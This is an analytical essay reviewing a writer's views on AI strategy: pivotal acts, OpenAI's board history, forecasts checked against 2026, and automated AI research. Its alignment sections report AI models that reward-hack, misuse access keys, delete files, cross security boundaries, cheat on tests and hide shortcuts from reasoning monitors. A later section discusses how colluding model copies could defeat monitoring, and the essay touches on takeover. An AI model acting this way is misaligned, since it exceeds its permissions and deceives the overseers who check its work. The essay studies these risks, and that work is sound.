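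Experiments with AI players of the board game Hex also give a little evidence on how much a small advantage matters. A player needed about twice its opponent's computing power to win two-thirds of the time. This matches a simple model in which each player draws one random number per unit of computing power, and the highest number wins. In that model, a player with ten times the computing power wins about 91% of games. A slightly stronger AI is therefore only a slight favourite at Hex. War allows far more surprises than a board game, which may help the more intelligent side, but a small lead may not always decide the outcome.

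### Who should do it

Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, had argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that even if someone has to stop dangerous AI projects, an AI company may be the wrong one to do it. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first company to build it does so safely and the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he rejected the conclusion that the first company should use its AGI to destroy its competitors' hardware.

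Critch thought that merely planning this would do harm. The company would have to hire people who were willing to sabotage others, which would make outsiders reluctant to cooperate and staff suspicious of one another. If it developed a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop it. Competitors who heard about the plan would be afraid and take more risks to develop the technology first. The AGI carrying out the attack might also be deceptive.

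Instead, a company could demonstrate alarming abilities to influential outsiders before it reached AGI, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation. Critch did want humanity to develop ways to shut down hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies weren't the ones planning to build them.

Several readers were more pessimistic about governments. John Wentworth asked how demonstrations would lead governments to cooperate to stop dangerous AI when they hadn't even banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, sketched how states and companies might each contribute part of a solution. To defend against rogue AI, some could design devices that disable computers with electromagnetic pulses, and others could install them in different countries.

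Yudkowsky replied by asking about the world dictatorship that would operate these devices and monitor every computer, and about the violence it would use on countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank that such plans are scary, and that vague plans only sound less scary. This is a fair criticism of Critch's example, but it doesn't address the worry about what happens inside and between companies when one of them plans an attack. Critch had claimed only that a shared process would be safer and more practical than one institution acting alone, not that it would succeed.

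Tyre's essay allows for Critch's approach. It concludes that the world needs "something like a pivotal act", which a single actor, a state or a coalition of states could carry out. A ban on dangerous AI, enforced by a coalition, would qualify. Jack Clark reported that AI company employees asked the US government in 2026 to support a slowdown, and such a ban would resemble that more than a secret attack by a laboratory. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had used the term even more broadly, for anything that ends the period of acute danger, including a cheap method of alignment that nearly everyone adopts, backed by regulation to catch the few who don't. A broader definition makes it easier to agree that the world needs a pivotal act, but people who agree on that may still disagree about what to do.

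A company acting alone might also fail. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI won't be able to build tiny machines that melt chips. It would have to hack into existing AI projects and then monitor the world to prevent new ones, and a weak attempt could escalate into nuclear war.

An engineer who replied to Critch made a similar point with Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Its creators knew exactly which equipment they were targeting, but the engineer estimated that it damaged only about 10% of the centrifuges. A pivotal act would have to stop every competitor. Building new machines would also be slow, because it requires factories, permits, repeated testing and electronic parts that can take 12 to 15 weeks to arrive.

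The engineer noted that a hostile AI would face the same delays. If so, Tyre's third property may not hold, and people would have more time to notice an attack coming. The delays that make a pivotal act harder to carry out would also make it less necessary, unless the hostile AI could hide its preparations.

### What OpenAI's board seat bought

Access to leading AI companies, which is first on Tyre's list for final crunch time, may have drawbacks. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In November 2023, a later board that also included people close to effective altruism fired the CEO, Sam Altman, who returned within days. When someone in a private chat credited Altman for putting effective altruists on the board at all, Tyre disagreed and posted their reply on LessWrong.

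In Tyre's reading, OpenAI had traded a board seat for the grant and, more importantly, for Open Philanthropy's endorsement. The endorsement helped OpenAI recruit effective altruists and discouraged them from denouncing it. They might otherwise have spread the view that groups trying to build AGI were doing something wrong. Instead, many privately thought OpenAI was harmful but mostly kept quiet in public, and some went to work there. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI was rich and famous and no longer needed their support. Tyre mentioned a rumour that Altman was dismissed after trying to remove Helen Toner from the board. Tyre highly doubted that Altman had planned his own dismissal, but observed that he ended up with more control.

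Tyre said they would bet at even odds that Altman had been tracking effective altruism as a threat to OpenAI's public image, but that they were far from these events and had no confidence about any of the political games. They didn't know whether the grant alone had changed effective altruists' attitudes, or what would have happened without it.

Readers offered other explanations. One pointed out that Altman was co-chair of the board at the time of the grant and wouldn't become chief executive for another two years. Another suspected that Altman had expected Elon Musk to run OpenAI and wanted a board of idealists who might one day remove him. In a separate discussion, a commenter said that young companies normally offer board seats to major funders, and that Altman had treated the offer more as a friendly invitation than a sale.

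Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel thought Tyre was unfairly portraying Altman as uniquely Machiavellian, and that the community paid too much attention to individuals. Tyre asked him which part was false or misleading. Tyre said they were trying to understand what had happened before deciding what to do about it, and that if the story was true, they should revise their view of how effective altruists had dealt with OpenAI in the late 2010s.

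Open Philanthropy's announcement supports part of Tyre's account by linking the grant to the board seat. It described the grant as the start of a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, so Open Philanthropy also expected to gain influence over safety. There is much less evidence about Altman's motives, and he could have made the same deal simply to raise money. It is also unclear whether effective altruists would have campaigned against OpenAI without the deal.

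Another reader defended Tyre's interest in the episode, arguing that researchers who care about safety keep joining whichever AI company has the most responsible image. That company had been OpenAI, and by the time of the discussion it was Anthropic.

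## Forecasts and open questions, compared with 2026

How soon people will need to prepare for final crunch time, or think about a pivotal act, depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. Tyre has written rough guesses about both, and some can now be checked against events.

### The 2024 scenario

In January 2024, Tyre went to a workshop where people wrote down what they thought was most likely to happen in AI that year. They then assumed it had happened and repeated the exercise for each following year, until either AI had disempowered humanity or the acute danger was over. (Tyre gives only the month, but the scenario begins with 2024 and the release of a model better than GPT-4.) Tyre spent about five hours on the scenario and later posted it with few changes, saying that it was not a confident statement of what was most likely and that its timeline was probably too fast.

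A scenario built this way will almost certainly go wrong somewhere. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the seven years from 2024 to 2030 had a 70% chance of going as predicted, given the years before it. The chance of the whole story coming true would be

0.7^7 ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. So it makes more sense to check the predictions one at a time.

For 2024, Tyre expected a model that would feel like "a somewhat better language model" and could book flights and write simple apps, but would get stuck in loops when left to work alone. He also expected companies to release small improvements more often, and any big breakthroughs to come outside language models. He was wrong about the breakthroughs, because in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Such models were a large advance in mathematics and programming.

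Tyre roughly anticipated how companies would make this kind of progress, but placed it in 2025. In the scenario, a leading company trains a language model on automatically generated programming problems, always slightly harder than those it can already solve. Software scores the solutions on qualities such as speed, memory use and readability. The model becomes able to do a professional software engineer's job, and then becomes better than the best hackers. The training also makes it better at physics, economics and biology. In 2026 the company releases it, and programmers study its designs as Go players studied AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players.

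Whether such a system existed by late 2026 depends on the kind of software work. AI was extremely good at large tasks whose results are easy to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on some software engineering (SWE) tasks that take people years or decades. These were fairly difficult tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. One example is rebuilding a video game's source code from the finished program, where a computer can compare the result with the original.

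The post makes this claim only for tasks whose results are easy to check, which excludes much of an engineer's job, such as deciding what to build. Tyre had also imagined Google's staff realising in 2026 that they were already superfluous, which goes well beyond what the post supports. The prediction was therefore about right for easily checked programming, but less clearly right for the job as a whole.

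Tyre's boldest prediction for 2026 was a cyberattack in which someone would flood the internet with AI bots, more or less to see if they could, leaving more than half of people unable to reach more than 90% of sites for a week. Nothing like this had happened by early December.

Tyre imagined a person launching the attack on purpose, but AI companies can also cause one unintentionally. The programmer Simon Willison compiled a timeline of an incident that year in which OpenAI accidentally attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

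In Tyre's scenario, a general inventor appears in 2029. Given a description of a problem, it takes only hours to design a device that solves it and test the design in simulation. Tyre expected physical invention to be harder than programming because simulations leave things out, so the best simulated design may not work in reality. Much of drug discovery is still difficult in the scenario's 2029 because it depends more on experiments.

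The inventor is one of several predictions that are not yet due:

| When | What Tyre expected |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | AI progress slows because there are too few chips, and too few factories to make them |
| 2027–2028 | Some companies have one human employee, and the first fully autonomous companies support themselves |
| 2027–2028 | AI makes hacking so cheap that computers become unusable for many purposes, and online banking suffers badly |
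| 2028 | Robotics starts to work |
| 2029 | A general inventor AI arrives, and its developer keeps it for internal use |
| 2030 | New cures, weapons and other inventions appear faster than people can follow, and governments consider taking over AI companies |

Tyre expected the chip shortage because AI can't do much to speed up construction or permits, and because much of what chip designer Nvidia knows isn't written down. Tyre also noted that the slowdown might never come. Once AI does the programming, researchers might find a better design than the transformer, which current language models are based on, and this could set off an intelligence explosion.

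### How hard is alignment?

In the scenario, companies reach 2029 with little reason to think their AI is safe except that misalignment hasn't caused a major problem yet. Tyre had already discussed why training might produce the wrong goals in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a long dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth published in November 2023. AI companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out, but if raters consistently miss a certain kind of bug, a model can learn to leave such bugs in. Yudkowsky had argued that an extremely capable AI that maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them.

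Tyre's March 2024 post, *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, offers a possible counterexample to a common argument for pessimism about AI. The argument is that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people use contraception, so an AI may likewise not want what its training rewards. But people in very different societies persistently pursue social status, which is quite an abstract goal. If evolution could instil that, perhaps developers can instil an abstract goal in an AI too.

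Status is an awkward example for an optimist, though. People who want status want others to think well of them. An AI that similarly wanted high ratings would have a stable goal that its developers didn't intend, which raises the problem of biased raters again.

Tyre was much more hopeful in a 2025 piece that they called a snapshot. They set aside all the arguments and asked which future felt realistic. The answer was not a considered position or even a provisional conclusion, and Tyre expected to have different impressions within a month. They also made no claims in the piece about an intelligence explosion.

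In the snapshot, prosaic alignment mostly works for AI agents as capable as human geniuses. Training causes reward hacking, which companies patch by training the model on examples of cheating and of honest behaviour for each trick. With a little work, the patches generalise, so agents learn the difference between good and bad behaviour and avoid even tricks no human has thought of. Companies have a strong incentive to get this right, because customers won't buy agents that lie and cheat. The agents are obedient and have no lasting goals of their own.

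A friend pointed out to Tyre that businesses might find ways to profit from untrustworthy agents, just as they manage unreliable workers. One reader added that the market punishes only the failures that customers notice. If an agent gets around a bank's fraud checks without telling its user, the user sees only that their payments go through smoothly and may be delighted with it.

Another reader said that the best reasoning models at the time were cheating or lying in almost every response, and asked whether Tyre was predicting a substantial improvement. Tyre replied that "one facet of me" was predicting this and expected visible improvement over the next few years, but that the prediction was not Tyre's own.

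The evidence from 2026 mostly counts against the snapshot. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, models working on difficult tasks sometimes use access keys they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries. The post's author had seen only a little of this, but others had reported it, chiefly Anthropic, which calls it "overeagerness" in the documents that accompany its models. The author speculates that many such failures come from a fairly general tendency to seek apparent success. This tendency resembles the status-seeking in Tyre's 2024 post, and patching individual tricks might not remove it. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI cheated at high rates on cybersecurity tasks.

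An accident at Google shows how a patch can make things worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* reported in October 2026 that Google had accidentally penalised a model for taking shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Tyre had argued that a model trying to cheat without getting caught would sometimes slip up, leaving a few obvious cases for people to find. That may still be true, but such cases will be rarer if developers accidentally train models to hide them.

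Tyre's optimism was about agents as capable as geniuses, and the snapshot gave no date for them, so better patches could still arrive in time. But *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that even success with reward hacking wouldn't be much evidence about how hard alignment is. If alignment only requires training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, it is about as difficult as building a steam engine, and people will probably manage it. The post argues that alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that we have little evidence against this.

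METR, which evaluates AI models, reached a related conclusion in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low, as the company claimed. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or other safeguards.

### Greedy or fearful?

In the snapshot's forecast, worries about deceptive AI would seem out of touch and rather like a conspiracy theory as the world got rich. Decision-makers would have to choose between enormous benefits and abstract concerns with almost no examples to support them. The world would be in a "greedy" mode, and companies and governments would eagerly use their best agents to automate AI research.

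In Tyre's 2024 scenario, AI companies don't ask the government for oversight until 2029. In 2026, people at the leading companies were already among those warning about the risks. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for slowing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

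The part of the prediction about greed held up better. Worries about AI had become respectable, but companies had given up very little because of them. Amodei opposed a general pause, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

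In comments from October 2025 about how fragile a slowdown might be, Tyre noted that many plans need governments to maintain an unstable arrangement for years or decades, so it matters how much a plan would have achieved if the arrangement collapsed early. If human-level AI can do useful alignment research, it can start as soon as it exists, and each extra year brings more progress. Some people would rather halt AI and use genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent researchers. That plan might achieve nothing for decades, because someone must develop the technology and the children may have to grow up. Tyre added that automated alignment research has this advantage only if it can work at all, and thought that whether it can was the more important question.

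### Will automated research cause an intelligence explosion?

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Tyre wrote a list of strategic questions and explained what each answer would change. The first was whether automating AI research would fail, or would work without leading to vastly superhuman AI within two years. Tyre hadn't seen a good argument for either outcome. If AI can do AI research as well as people can, it should produce better AI researchers, which should speed up progress again.

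If Tyre were wrong, they would worry less about a sudden takeover, because no company or AI would be likely to get far ahead. The main danger would be people gradually losing control, perhaps followed by an abrupt AI coup. Tyre would also see less urgency in warning the government about an explosion.

The best counterargument Tyre could think of was that language models can't do new conceptual work, however good they become at running experiments, and that superintelligence requires such work. Tyre doubted both claims, but especially the second, because most AI research seems to consist of trying ten plausible ideas and seeing which one works.

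One reader agreed that the first part was unlikely. AI companies employ thousands of researchers who come up with new ideas, and could train models to imitate them or reward models for ideas that work in small experiments. The reader thought this would cost more than training models to program, but was not fundamentally different.

A different reader thought language models could automate the research that companies now do and still never become generally intelligent, because that research wouldn't lead there. Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't enough for superintelligence. Another reader thought superintelligence might need new kinds of chips, which would probably take more than two years to design, test, manufacture and install.

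Computing power could also limit the speed of research. Tyre considered the possibility that most progress comes from larger training runs, not better algorithms, and thought about building a quantitative model. A very simple one shows what is at stake. Suppose that a fraction s of research time goes to waiting for computers, and that AI makes everything else k times faster. Overall, research speeds up by a factor of

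1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If s is one half and k is 10, research goes about 1.8 times as fast, and no value of k can more than double the speed. If s is one tenth, with k still 10, it goes about 5.3 times as fast. The model doesn't account for choosing better experiments, which would reduce the waiting.

Evidence about the actual speed-up differs between two leading companies. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these estimates. A month earlier, according to Decrypt, Google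 DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress and attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and organisational investment.

Both findings could be true, since the companies measured progress differently and may use AI differently in research. Google's account also changed. In an interview published at the end of November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Even METR's estimate doesn't establish that an explosion has begun, because the pace would have to keep increasing as AI improved, and a fixed supply of computing power could limit the speedup to a single doubling. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* calls the speed of this feedback one of the biggest blank spots in the author's model and says others probably don't know it either.

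### What the date would change

Tyre thought political work should depend on when the critical part of an intelligence explosion would come, when people have the most influence over it. If it came between 2025 and 2029, all advocacy should aim to inform and mobilise the current US government. If it came between 2030 and 2034, Tyre would still recommend some policies to this administration, but would mainly build relationships and prepare plans for the next one. If it came between 2035 and 2039, Tyre would try to improve the quality of American government in general, or help competent candidates reach the presidency, but admitted not having thought much about how to do that.

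The periods don't quite match the American calendar. The next two presidential terms begin in 2029 and 2033, and there is no presidential election in 2034, the year Tyre mentions. But the reasoning still works. A Redwood Research post puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 slightly below 30%, up from about 15%. On those odds, full automation will more likely than not come after the current president leaves office, though the best chance to influence it could come earlier. Informing the current government is still worthwhile at nearly 30%, but putting all political effort there would be a mistake.

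The answers to some of Tyre's other questions could change the plan regardless of the date. If a single insight let AI running on only a few chips learn as flexibly as people do, controlling the supply of chips would be almost useless. And if agents take their goals mainly from instructions, not from training, one copy of a model could work on curing cancer while another watched it. The copies would be equally capable, so the watcher should be able to spot any cheating the worker could devise. Tyre saw that this could fail if the copies colluded, either because training had given them the same hidden goal or because they had different goals and made a deal.

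Tyre also wanted to know which parts of alignment research people could safely leave to AI, and whether they could tell real progress from "superhuman slop". Without an answer, they might think alignment was being handled when it wasn't.
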